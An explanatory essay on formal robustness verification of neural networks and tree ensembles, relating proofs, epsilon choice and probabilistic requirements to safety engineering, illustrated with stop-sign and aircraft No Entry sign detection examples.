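# Formal robustness of neural networks and tree models, and what it shows about system safety

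## What a robustness proof says and what a safety requirement asks

Robustness verification uses mathematical proof to show that a trained machine-learning model keeps giving an acceptable output when its input changes a little. Most of this work concerns neural networks, and some concerns models built from decision trees. Safety engineering is a separate discipline that deals with whole machines, such as cars or aircraft. Safety engineers try to establish how a machine could hurt someone, how likely that is, and how to keep the risk acceptable. Both fields are relevant when a manufacturer wants to put a trained model in such a machine and has to show that the result is safe enough.

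*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) points out that a test checks one input. A robustness proof covers every input in a region, but it establishes less about those inputs than it first appears to. Explaining why requires some definitions from formal verification and system safety.

### The models

A trained model is a function that takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns an output. A regressor returns a quantity, such as the distance to the car ahead. A classifier returns one class from a fixed list, usually by computing a score for each class and picking the highest. The margin is the score of the required class minus the best score among the others, so a positive margin means the classifier picks the required class. For a camera image, the features are pixel values, and a single high-definition frame has over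 six million of them (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*).

Each layer of a feed-forward neural network multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights A, adds a vector b, applies an activation function and passes the result to the next layer. In a ReLU network the activation function is max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example with two inputs. Three neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂), and the output adds the first two and subtracts the third. The result is always the larger of x₁ and x₂. Bollig then replaces the weights with arbitrary-looking decimals and keeps the same connections. The inputs 4 and 9 now give 9.026, which looks like an approximate maximum, but it is no longer clear what function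 the network computes. Trained networks are like this second example, but with far more weights.

A decision tree sends an input through a series of threshold tests, usually on one feature at a time, until it reaches a leaf that holds the output. Each leaf therefore corresponds to a box in the input space, and a balanced tree of depth d has 2^d leaves. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) treats the two main ways of combining many trees, random forests and gradient boosting machines, as one for the purposes of proof. A random forest averages the outputs of its trees, while a gradient boosting machine trains each tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones and sums their outputs. In both, the output is constant inside a box and can jump at its edge.

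### Local robustness

Ideally, researchers would prove that a classifier is correct, but for images nobody knows how to state that mathematically. Bollig remarks that it is extremely hard to specify which arrays of pixels show a dog, and that anyone who could do so would probably not need a neural network. Researchers therefore prove properties that they can specify, and a discovery in 2013 made robustness the most popular of these.

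Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and used optimisation to find a very small change that would flip the label. They succeeded for every sample they tried, in every network they studied, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals by eye. They named such inputs adversarial examples. Random noise rarely has the same effect. On one small network for handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, deliberately chosen changes of about 0.058 per pixel made the network misclassify every training image, while random noise of 0.1, almost twice the size, caused no errors. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reports that Biggio and colleagues independently discovered the weakness as a security problem, and researchers are still trying to explain it.

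Local robustness is the property that excludes adversarial examples near a given input. Take a classifier f, an input x and a number ε (epsilon). The classifier is locally robust at x if

for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x′) = f(x).

Local robustness at an input x requires a classifier to give every input x′ within distance ε of x the same class as x. These inputs x′ form the perturbation set, which in this case is called an epsilon-ball. For a regressor, the output must stay within a stated tolerance instead. Global robustness requires the same around every possible input. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (2025) observes that a classifier with a boundary between classes on continuous features cannot be globally robust in this strict form, because some inputs always lie right beside the boundary.

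The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. Two norms are common. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single feature, and the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. Suppose a model has two features and x = (0.5, 0.5). Moving to (0.42, 0.42) is a change of 0.08 under ℓ∞ and of about 0.113 under ℓ2. With ε = 0.1 the new point lies inside the ℓ∞ ball, which is a square with sides of 0.2, but outside the ℓ2 ball, which is a circle of radius 0.1. The difference grows with the number of features: in a frame with six million of them, changing every one by ε is a change of nearly 2,500ε under ℓ2. An epsilon quoted without its norm is close to meaningless. (How large epsilon ought to be is a harder matter, and a later section takes it up.)

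Robustness can also be proved by hand for a model with two features. Suppose a classifier answers "stop" when 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.8 is positive and "go" otherwise. At (0.5, 0.5) the score is 0.7. Under ℓ∞, the worst case is both features falling together, which lowers the score by 7 for each unit of change, so no change smaller than 0.7 / 7 = 0.1 can flip the answer. Under ℓ2, the worst case is a change perpendicular to the boundary and towards it. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) gives the safe radius for linear classifiers as the score divided by the length of the weight vector, which here is 0.7 / 5 = 0.14. Neural networks and tree ensembles generally can't be checked with a single division like this, because the worst point can be almost anywhere in the ball.

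### Proofs and failed attacks

A way to gain confidence with less computation is to attack the model, searching the ball for an adversarial example and calling the model robust if none turns up. But the search can miss examples that exist. Take the two-feature classifier again with ε = 0.11 under ℓ∞, slightly above the largest radius at which it is robust. The answer flips in one small corner, about 0.4% of the square, and a hundred random points would miss that corner roughly two times out of three. Serious attacks search much more effectively than random sampling, but they can also miss examples, so a stronger attack may later break a model that survived, as *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) warns. Brau and colleagues describe this as the common pattern of the field, in which researchers propose a defence, show that it holds against known attacks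 and then see a stronger or merely better-tuned attack weaken it.

A verifier takes a model, an input and an epsilon, and tries to determine whether the model's prediction stays the same for every input within epsilon of the original. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) classifies the result as proved, counterexample found, or inconclusive. Two properties of the verifier determine how far to trust these results.

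- A sound verifier never reports a property as proved when it is false.
- A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves the property or finds a counterexample.

A sound verifier can be incomplete, meaning that it fails to prove some properties that are true. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) uses the term "false alarm" for a tool reporting a correct program as incorrect. Many practical tools accept incompleteness because complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and the running time of every known method can grow exponentially on the hardest cases. For a safety engineer, unsoundness is much more serious than incompleteness, because it puts false statements into the evidence rather than leaving visible gaps.

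Certifiers, the programs that issue robustness guarantees for individual predictions, can themselves be wrong. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, Tobler et al. (2025) examined a published certifier and found that it certified any output whose scores were all equal as robust at every epsilon. Such an output has a margin of zero, so even a tiny change to the input may change the prediction. Tobler et al. also showed that an attacker who knows the model's weights can find inputs that trigger the error. A more general problem is that soundness proofs usually assume the model calculates with exact real numbers, which computers do not do. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) examines what this means for deployed networks.

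### Hazards and safety requirements

The safety vocabulary is easiest to learn from an example. In *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a report for the British standards body BSI, Hawkins (2025) describes a self-driving car that has to obey stop signs. Software cleans up each camera frame, draws a box around every object it detects and passes the contents of each box to a classifier, which labels the sign. The labels and positions go into a database of objects around the car, which a decision component uses to control the brakes, accelerator and steering.

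A hazard is a state or event that can lead to harm. SEBoK's *System Safety*, an entry in an online reference work for systems engineers, quotes an American military standard that defines it as "a real or potential condition that could lead to an unplanned event". In Hawkins's car, one hazard is entering a junction at speed after missing the stop sign. Another is braking for a sign that does not exist, which could cause a rear-end collision. Both hazards arise from how the car behaves in its surroundings, since a misread image causes no harm until something acts on it.

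ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, as reproduced in the Korean glossary *ISO 26262 용어*. It restricts "hazard" to harm from malfunctioning behaviour, which fits learned models badly. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) stress that a model can work exactly as its developers trained it but not as they intended, so a hazard can arise without a malfunction. A companion standard, ISO/PAS 21448, addresses such cases.

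Under ISO 26262, engineers rate how often a hazardous situation is likely to arise, how well a driver could control it and how severe the outcome could be. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) explains how these ratings combine into one of four automotive safety integrity levels, from A to D, with D the most stringent (ISO, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, 2018). The level determines which requirements and safety measures developers must apply to each function, but it does not measure how often the model errs.

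A safety requirement is a condition on the system, or on a part of it, that keeps the risk from a hazard acceptable. In Hawkins's car, the detector must correctly locate stop signs on the vehicle's path in 95% of the frames in which a sign stands within 80 metres. These figures come from a permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles and the car's stopping distance, as the next section explains. The requirement allows an error in one frame out of twenty because the decision component receives results from many frames of each sign. It applies only within the operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is specified to operate. For this car, those conditions include the types of sign on its roads.

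An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Safety engineers often call it a "safety case". *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) explains how to build one for a learned component. Its top claim is that, in the defined environment, the component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it. A robustness proof can be one item of evidence in such a case, alongside test results and records about the training data.

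### Robust and wrong

The robustness formula has little in common with the stop-sign requirement. The formula contains a function, an input, a norm and a number, whereas the requirement is defined by signs, a distance from the vehicle and a share of frames.

A robustness condition does not take hazards into account. A model violates it if a small change to the input turns "stop" into "give way", and equally if the change turns one parking sign into another, although only the first error could send a car into crossing traffic. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, who verify robustness and the range of a model's outputs, say that these two properties are generally not enough to ensure safety and that safety engineers typically define richer requirements.

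The robustness condition also doesn't account for how likely each input is. An altered image that no camera will ever record counts as much as one that appears daily, so a model can fail the condition and still meet a requirement about frames on real roads. Szegedy and colleagues found alterations that made a digit network misclassify every training image, but the network made no mistakes on the same images under stronger random noise. When a model passes, proofs around ten thousand test images don't show how much of the camera's actual input falls inside the proven balls. That depends on the operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs that the system meets in use, and the proofs contain no information about it.

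The most important gap for safety is that the formula doesn't include the correct answer. It only compares two of the model's outputs, f(x′) and f(x), so a classifier that labels every image "no sign" passes at every input and for every epsilon. Brau and colleagues note that certificates in general establish that a prediction is stable, so if a certified model is confidently wrong at x, it is also confidently wrong all around x.

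Researchers partly fix this by choosing inputs whose labels they know. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* defines local robustness using the sample's correct class instead of f(x). Certified accuracy, a common summary figure, likewise counts only the test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust at a stated epsilon. This is an improvement, but it depends on labels, which a car doesn't have for new images from the road. To certify correctness there, the model would need access to the true label when it makes its prediction, and Brau and colleagues judge that no current approach comes close.

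Suppose a stop sign has faded in the sun and the classifier reads it as a give-way sign by a wide margin. A sound verifier can correctly certify that frame as robust, which proves that the classifier also misreads every other image in the epsilon ball around it. Hawkins's design relies on the car seeing each sign in several frames, so that one misread frame need not matter. But any later frame inside the ball will also be misread, and the larger the certified epsilon, the more images share the mistake.

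## Deriving the model's requirement from a hazard

Safety engineers start with how a machine could hurt someone and derive a requirement for each of its parts. For a learned component, they need to do this before choosing a robustness property, because it shows which of the model's errors matter and how many the rest of the system can tolerate. The usual steps, according to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), are hazard analysis, risk assessment, mitigation and the specification of safety requirements. Hawkins's stop-sign requirement came from such a process. Its 80 metres came from the car's stopping distance, and its 95% came from the permitted number of missed signs.

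It is hard to derive a numerical requirement for a neural network from these steps. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found in *The missing link* that earlier safety cases for automated driving left this derivation out. One template set a limit on crashes per million miles at the top and claimed at the bottom that a detector recognises traffic lights in 87% of images, but gave no argument connecting the two.

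Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through the whole derivation for an aircraft. The example is an emergency braking system that watches for No Entry signs while the aircraft taxis. A neural network examines each image from a forward-facing camera, a post-processing step decides whether a sign is really there, and a controller then alerts the crew. (The system can also brake by itself, but Pai leaves that function out.)

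### From a failure condition to a number

Aviation engineers call a hazard a failure condition. The relevant one here is a malfunction of the alert, and Pai concentrates on the case where a sign is present but no alert comes. Pai adapted the system from one in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*, by Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024). Pai objects that they treated a missing alert as a loss of the alerting function. An alert can be missing even when every part of the system works, because the network didn't recognise the sign.

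The assessment then rates this failure condition as minor, because pilots look out for No Entry signs anyway and the alert is a second layer of protection. US guidance allows a minor failure condition an average probability of up to 10⁻³ per flight hour. This limit is a quantitative safety objective, and it gets stricter as the consequences get worse. If the aircraft relied on the network alone, the limit for the same network would probably be much lower.

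Engineers then divide the permitted probability among the parts of the system using a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure condition back to the events that could cause it. An alert could be missing because of a fault in the cockpit warning system or the braking controller, a random hardware failure, or because the learned component failed to confirm the sign. The learned component is allowed a failure probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. The assessment assumes two No Entry signs on an average flight, so it halves this figure to 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai states the result per taxi operation, but in effect it permits one missed sign in 5,000.

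Putting a neural network into a fault tree departs from normal practice. Engineers usually leave software errors out of this arithmetic and control them through rigorous development instead, because a program doesn't fail at random. A trained network doesn't either: the same image always produces the same output. Pai's answer is that the images themselves arrive with certain probabilities. The network's failure probability is the total probability of all the images that it gets wrong:

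P(failure) = sum of P(x) over every image x for which f(x) is incorrect.

The failure probability therefore depends on both the network and its operational profile. The same network could meet its target at one airport and miss it at another where the signs are dirtier.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) combines a structured hazard study with a fault tree to give the learned component its share of the permitted probability. Where no simple formula connects the component to the accident, engineers can simulate the whole system. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (2023) does this for aircraft collision avoidance. It describes a detector by three numbers and counts the simulated near mid-air collisions.

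### Twelve images and a vote

The target concerns signs, but the network processes images, so Pai has to work out how many images the system gets of each sign. The aircraft taxis at up to 15.43 metres per second, a pilot needs 3 seconds to react, and the brakes can slow the aircraft by 6 metres per second every second. The aircraft therefore travels about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and about 20 more while it brakes. The system has to detect a sign from at most 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for collecting images. The design uses a window of 12 images, which the system can collect in that time if the network processes about ten per second.

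The post-processing step confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. The system therefore misses the sign if the network misses it in 7 or more.

Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image, and suppose for now that the images fail independently. The probability of missing it in 7 particular images and detecting it in the other 5 is then p⁷(1 − p)⁵. There are 792 ways to choose which 7 images fail. Adding the cases of 8 to 12 misses gives the binomial formula

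P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. With p = 0.1, exactly 7 misses have a probability of about 4.7 × 10⁻⁵, exactly 8 add about 0.3 × 10⁻⁵, and the remaining terms are negligible. The total is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the target. The total reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai therefore requires a miss probability of at most 0.1 per image and treats 0.124 as the limit.

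On paper, a network that misses one image in ten can be good enough for a system that may miss only one sign in 5,000. The limit on p depends heavily on the voting rule. By the same formula, it would fall to about 0.083 if the rule needed 7 detections and rise to about 0.17 if it needed 5. Dmitriev and colleagues had used a different formula and chosen 5 detections and a miss probability of 0.19 per image. For those values, Pai's formula gives a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴ of missing the sign, twice the target. Requiring fewer detections also makes false alarms more likely. Pai leaves false alarms out by assuming that nothing else in view resembles a No Entry sign, and concedes that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

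Engineers can't observe p directly and have to estimate it from test images. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured error rate is likely to be from the true one. To keep the difference within a tolerance t, except with probability δ, the number of independent samples must be at least

ln(2/δ) / (2t²).

Pai sets δ to 0.001 and t to 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, which gives 7.601 / 0.000288, or 26,393 samples. If the network misses 10% of them, its true miss rate is very probably below 11.2%, and the binomial formula gives about 10⁻⁴ for that rate. But the samples must be independent and representative of real use, and many images from a video of one approach to one sign are neither.

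### When the images fail together

The binomial formula has the same weakness. Twelve images taken in about a second show the same sign in the same light through the same lens, so the network's misses on them aren't independent. Suppose the network misses one sign in ten and misses it in all 12 images. The miss probability per image is still 0.1, so the network meets its requirement. But the system misses a sign with probability 0.1, 500 times the target.

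Much weaker dependence can also break the target. Suppose one sign in a hundred has faded so badly that the network misses it in every image, while the miss probability for all other signs is about 0.091. The average miss probability per image is again 0.1, but the system misses at least 1% of signs, 50 times the target rate. To meet the target, fewer than one sign in 5,000 can be this faded, however well the network handles the rest.

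How likely this is depends on why the network errs. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by the European aviation regulator EASA and the company Daedalean, describes errors so isolated that changing a single pixel might correct them. After such an error, the next frame is no more likely than usual to be wrong. But in conditions that the model's training data covered poorly, errors are more likely to occur in consecutive frames. The report recommends measuring error rates separately for different parts of the operating conditions, because a good average can hide poor performance in one of them.

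Robustness proofs mostly help with the isolated errors. A proof around a correctly read frame rules out such errors on images close to that frame. The vote over 12 images already corrects for most isolated errors, but it can't correct for a long run of errors, which a robust model can still produce if it consistently misreads a sign.

Runs of errors occur in real video. *Towards Causal Physical Error Discovery in Video Analytics Systems* (2024) analyses a surveillance scene in which a group of people walked towards a dark area. The system undercounted them much more often as the light around them dimmed.

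Salay and colleagues met the same difficulty with a car approaching a stopped vehicle. From physics and simulation, they worked out that a crash requires at least 14 missed frames out of at most 55. Using a public driving dataset and allowing for sampling error, they put the detector's miss rate at no more than 6.7% in ordinary scenes. If misses are independent, the binomial formula gives a crash probability of about 1 in 87,000 per approach. If a single miss meant that every frame failed, the probability would be 6.7%, nearly 6,000 times higher. They accept independence for typical cars but say it fails for unusual ones, because a detector that misses such a car once will probably keep missing it. Independence also depends on the cause of the errors. Errors due to rain may be independent from frame to frame, but a reflective car body affects every frame.

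Their remedy is to split the driving conditions into groups and give each its own miss rate and, where necessary, its own formula. This requires enough data for every group. In their example, crowded scenes were 3.5% of the total but contributed almost 90% of the calculated risk. The detector missed cars slightly less often in crowded scenes (4.5% of frames, against 5.2% in ordinary scenes), but the test set had only 67 crowded frames, so the margin for sampling error was much larger.

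Pai accepts that successive images are not independent, but defends assuming independence because the formula only sets the requirements, which engineers must then verify using realistic, dependent image sequences. Pai also argues that any network verified against the requirements will meet the safety objective, because the requirements meet it "by construction" and random errors lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure.

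The part about verification is sound, but the rest is overstated. The requirements meet the objective by construction only if failures on different images are assumed to be independent. A network that fails on every image of one sign in ten satisfies the per-image limit of 0.1, but its rate of missed signs is 500 times the objective. Pai's top requirement, the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation, does protect the aircraft, provided that someone tests it directly on whole approaches. For 95% confidence, that test would require about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign. A reviewer who sees only a per-image miss rate should therefore ask for results on complete sequences.

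### Requirements as contracts

Pai's numbers also depend on conditions outside the network. The camera has to work and be in the right position, nothing else in view may look like a No Entry sign, the images must arrive uncorrupted and in order, and pre-processing must not add anything harmful to them. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, gives a form for requirements that makes such conditions explicit. A safety contract is a guarantee that the component must fulfil whenever its inputs satisfy stated assumptions:

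for every input i, if A(i) holds, then G(i, M(i)) holds.

Here A stands for the assumptions, M(i) for the component's output after post-processing, and G for the guarantee. In Pai's example, an input is a sequence of 12 images that show a No Entry sign, and the guarantee is that the component confirms the sign. If mud covers the camera, the assumptions fail and the contract does not guarantee the output, so engineers need a separate argument that the assumptions hold in operation.

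A single missed sign breaks such a contract. Burton considers it impossible in practice to prove one for all the inputs of a realistic system, and replaces it with a probabilistic version. In this version, at least a stated share of the inputs that satisfy A, weighted by how often they occur, must also satisfy G. For the braking system, this minimum share is 0.9998. Burton adds that any measured failure rate is an approximation, because nobody can characterise the distribution of inputs perfectly for a system as complex as a self-driving car.

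A guarantee can limit more than the average error rate. Burton's examples include robustness to small changes, such as different lighting or sensor noise, and a maximum number of successive errors, which directly addresses dependence between frames.

In Burton's causal model, causes such as gaps in the training data leave the trained model with a weakness, and certain inputs then trigger an error. The error becomes dangerous if post-processing doesn't catch it and the system acts on it. Lack of robustness is one such weakness, and a proof can show that it is absent around particular inputs. Inferring a failure rate for the whole system from that proof still takes what Burton calls a "leap of faith", which engineers should make as small as possible by combining different kinds of evidence.

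### Which requirements a proof can settle

A verifier needs a statement about every member of a set. Most requirements that engineers derive from a hazard don't have this form, because they permit some failures and limit how often they happen. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) translated 21 requirements for an aircraft perception system into formal logic, and 19 were probabilistic. One of the other 2 requires that the component choosing between sensors "shall always" be accurate under ideal conditions.

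The braking system's requirements divide similarly. The last row of the table is a typical robustness requirement, which Pai's list does not include.

| Requirement | Form | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Miss fewer than 2 in 10,000 signs | Probabilistic | Tests on whole approaches |
| Miss the sign in at most 10% of images | Probabilistic | Tests on representative images |
| Confirm a sign whenever at least 6 of 12 images contain a detection | For all 4,096 patterns of hits and misses | Proof, or a check of every pattern |
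| Detect the sign in every image within a stated distance of a given image | For all images in the perturbation set | Robustness proof |

Pai also sets a "tolerable miss ratio" of 0.187 per window, the expected share of misses plus one standard deviation. This makes sense only as a statistical criterion, although it looks like a limit on every window. A network with independent errors and a miss probability of exactly 0.1 would exceed it in about 11% of windows.

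The only requirement on Pai's list that suits formal proof concerns the voting rule, which is a few lines of ordinary code. Pai leaves the network's robustness to future work and suggests reserving part of the permitted error of 0.124 for failures caused by disturbed or abnormal images. Robustness would then be another probability in the safety argument.

Engineers could still write a requirement that the network must meet for every input in a set. They might take recorded approaches to a sign and require that, for every change of brightness up to a stated limit, the network still detects the sign in at least 6 of the 12 images. A proof would cover the 12 images together, so it wouldn't have to assume that misses are independent, but it would apply only to those recordings. The engineers would also have to choose the limit on the brightness change themselves, because Pai's derivation ends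 with a permitted miss rate, which doesn't determine a norm or an epsilon.

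## Choosing the property and the size of the perturbation

To turn a permitted miss rate into a property that a verifier can check, engineers must choose a set of inputs and a condition that the output must meet for all of them. If they choose poorly, they may get a valid proof about input changes that never occur in use, or set a condition that no useful model could meet.

### Properties around one input

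An epsilon-ball treats every feature alike, which suits inputs such as pixels that share a unit and a typical error. When features differ, each can have its own limit:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every feature i.

This set is a box, and an ℓ∞ ball is the special case in which all the limits are equal. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024) use such a list of limits in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*. For a categorical feature, such as vehicle type, they set the distance between two values to 0 if they match and 1 if they don't, so any limit below 1 keeps the category fixed.

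Boxes also work for inputs with no natural unit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for text classifiers in which a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The benchmark's designers generated rewordings of a sentence and took the smallest box that contained them all. The two best tools proved 418 of the 1,080 cases and found counterexamples in the other 662. Some of these counterexamples may be harmless, because the boxes also contain points that match no sentence.

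The output condition needs to be chosen as carefully as the input set. Requiring the predicted class to stay the same is often stricter than necessary to prevent the hazard. In *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) relax this requirement by accepting any class among the model's top k predictions for the original image. For safety, it makes more sense to take the accepted classes from the hazard analysis and require f(x′) ∈ S, where S contains every label that leads the vehicle to act safely.

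For a regressor, the usual condition is output stability:

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ t.

The tolerance t should be based on the requirements of the controller that uses the output. If the model's estimate for the original input is wrong by e, its estimate for a changed input can be wrong by up to e + t. Engineers who know the true value should therefore use it in the formula in place of f(x).

### Rules from domain knowledge

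Sometimes engineers don't know the right output but do know which way it should move. A braking distance, for example, should not get shorter as speed rises. Monotonicity expresses this. If x and x′ differ only in feature i, then

xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

The competition includes monotonicity properties for networks that estimate the size of database queries and networks that predict wear in aircraft parts. Monotonicity is a weak property by itself, because a model that always returns the same number satisfies it.

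An if-then rule is more informative. It requires the output to lie in a set B whenever the input lies in a region A. For an aircraft collision-avoidance network, the rule might be that it never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. The rule doesn't depend on the model's answer at any test input, so it avoids certifying a stable mistake. ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft, has ten properties over five inputs. Ladner and colleagues report that three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property in 2026, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

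If-then rules suit inputs with a physical meaning, such as distance, speed and angle, but rarely suit images, because nobody can specify the region of image inputs that a rule should cover.

### Properties of the whole model

A Lipschitz bound limits how steeply a model's scores can change anywhere in the domain. For each class i, it requires

|fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x′)| ≤ Kᵢ ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′.

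If the model picks class a, its lead over class b can shrink by at most Kₐ + K_b per unit of change in the input, where Kₐ and K_b are the Lipschitz constants of the two class scores. If the lead is 0.6 and both constants are 3, class b can't overtake class a within a distance of 0.1. Computing this distance takes one division per rival class, so a system can do it for every new input during operation. But the constants have to cover the steepest part of the whole domain, which makes the guaranteed distance too small elsewhere. Tree ensembles have no such bound unless their output is constant, because otherwise it jumps at the edges of the boxes into which the trees divide the input.

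No classifier with a boundary between classes on continuous features can be strictly globally robust, however small ε is. If we move from an input that the model labels "stop" to one that it labels "go" in steps shorter than ε, the label has to change during some step. The two ends of that step are within ε of each other but in different classes.

One fix is to let the model abstain. Athavale and colleagues describe a method that adds an extra class for inputs whose two highest scores are too close together, with a threshold that depends on the Lipschitz constants. With the constants above and ε = 0.1, the model would abstain whenever the gap between those scores was below 0.6. Two inputs within ε of each other can then never get different real classes, although the model may abstain on one of them.

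The other repair uses the model's confidence, the highest of its class scores after rescaling so that they add up to 1. Athavale and colleagues require the following for all pairs of inputs within ε:

if conf(x) > τ, then class(x) = class(x′).

Inputs near a decision boundary no longer break the condition if the model has low confidence there. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) consider this condition too strict and use a symmetric version, which applies only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold τ on both inputs. Suppose a model labels an image "dog" with 95% confidence, and changing a few pixels turns the label into "cat" with 60% confidence. With τ at 80%, this pair violates the original condition but satisfies the symmetric one. They reason that a system can reject any answer below 80%.

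They also give an example that can be checked by hand. A classifier on a single number x gives class 0 the score x and class 1 the score zero. Its confidence exceeds 75% when x is more than about 1.1 from zero. With ε = 1.5, the symmetric condition holds, because confident inputs of different classes are at least about 2.2 apart. The original condition fails, because the model confidently assigns 1.1 to class 0 but assigns −0.4 to class 1.

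Whether a rejected answer is harmless depends on the system. In Pai's braking system, a rejected image of a No Entry sign would count as a miss, so a network could satisfy the symmetric condition and still miss many signs because of small disturbances. A network that is never confident also satisfies both conditions. A reviewer should therefore ask on what share of realistic inputs the network's confidence exceeds τ.

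The size of the network and its input also limits where these tools can be used. Earlier tools for this property could handle about 15 ReLU neurons. The 2026 tool handles layers of 500 neurons and inputs with 561 features, which is enough for some sensor data but not for a camera frame with millions of pixel values.

### From sensor error to epsilon

For physical inputs, engineers can calculate epsilon from an error budget, a list of the possible errors in a reading. Suppose a model takes an aircraft's altitude, from 0 to 10,000 m, and its speed, from 0 to 100 m/s. Calibration error could put the altitude off by 25 m, and noise could add 15 m. If the aircraft climbs at 10 m/s and the reading is one second old, the delay adds another 10 m, for a total of 50 m. A similar budget for speed gives 2 m/s.

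Developers usually scale features to the range from 0 to 1 before training, and the errors have to be scaled in the same way:

- altitude: 50 / 10,000 = 0.005
- speed: 2 / 100 = 0.02

No single ε fits both the altitude and speed errors. With ε = 0.02, the model has to tolerate an altitude error of 200 m, four times the real one, and might fail verification only because of these larger errors. With ε = 0.005, the proof covers speed errors only up to 0.5 m/s, although the real error can reach 2 m/s. A box with limits of 0.005 for altitude and 0.02 for speed matches the actual errors. If a tool accepts only one ε, engineers can get the same box by measuring altitude in units of 50 m and speed in units of 2 m/s, and then setting ε = 1.

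These limits assume that the centre of the box is a true value, such as one from a simulator. If the centre is a sensor reading, it may be 50 m too high while another reading of the same altitude is 50 m too low. The two can differ by 100 m, so the limits have to double to cover every reading of the same situation.

Many of the errors that sensor makers quote cover only 95% of readings. If both figures here are of this kind and the errors are independent, nearly 10% of inputs will fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply. In Burton's terms, the box is an assumption in a safety contract, and somebody has to show how often it holds.

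An epsilon can also be too large for the task. Suppose the model must warn the crew when the true altitude is below 300 m. With an epsilon of 50 m, the box around 320 m reaches down to 270 m, where the model should warn, so a model that is robust at 320 m must be wrong somewhere in the box. An if-then rule avoids this conflict by requiring a warning at every measured altitude below 350 m, because the true altitude might be below 300 m.

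### What 8/255 covers

For images, epsilon rarely comes from an error budget. A common value is 8/255 under ℓ∞. Each colour value in a typical image is a whole number from 0 to 255, so this epsilon lets every value rise or fall by up to 8, independently of the others. Even for a small colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, the ball can contain 17³⁰⁷² images. These include images altered by faint sensor noise, mild compression or a uniform brightening of about 3%, as well as any deliberate manipulation within the same limit.

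But it leaves out most of what weather and movement do to an image. Haze that mixes in 10% white raises a black pixel by about 25 levels. A small rotation moves the edge of a letter by a pixel or two, which can turn dark pixels into light ones. A speck of mud may cover only 1% of a sign, but the pixels under it can change by 200 levels.

A larger epsilon doesn't solve this. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the ball of radius ε = 0.5 around every image contains the same uniform grey picture. The classifier assigns that picture a single class, so it can't be robust at images of two different classes. In *Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles against Real-World Composite Geometric Perturbations*, Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani (2023) also advise against using a large epsilon to capture such changes, because it degrades the image too much.

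### Sets built from physical changes

The alternative is to model the physical change itself. Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, describe haze with a single number h between 0 and 1:

x′ = (1 − h)x + hC,

where C is the colour of the haze. At h = 0 the image is unchanged, and at h = 1 only the haze remains. For stronger contrast, they replace each value x with (x − 0.5h) / (1 − h) and cut off anything below 0 or above 1. For blur, they replace each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and h controls how widely the weights spread.

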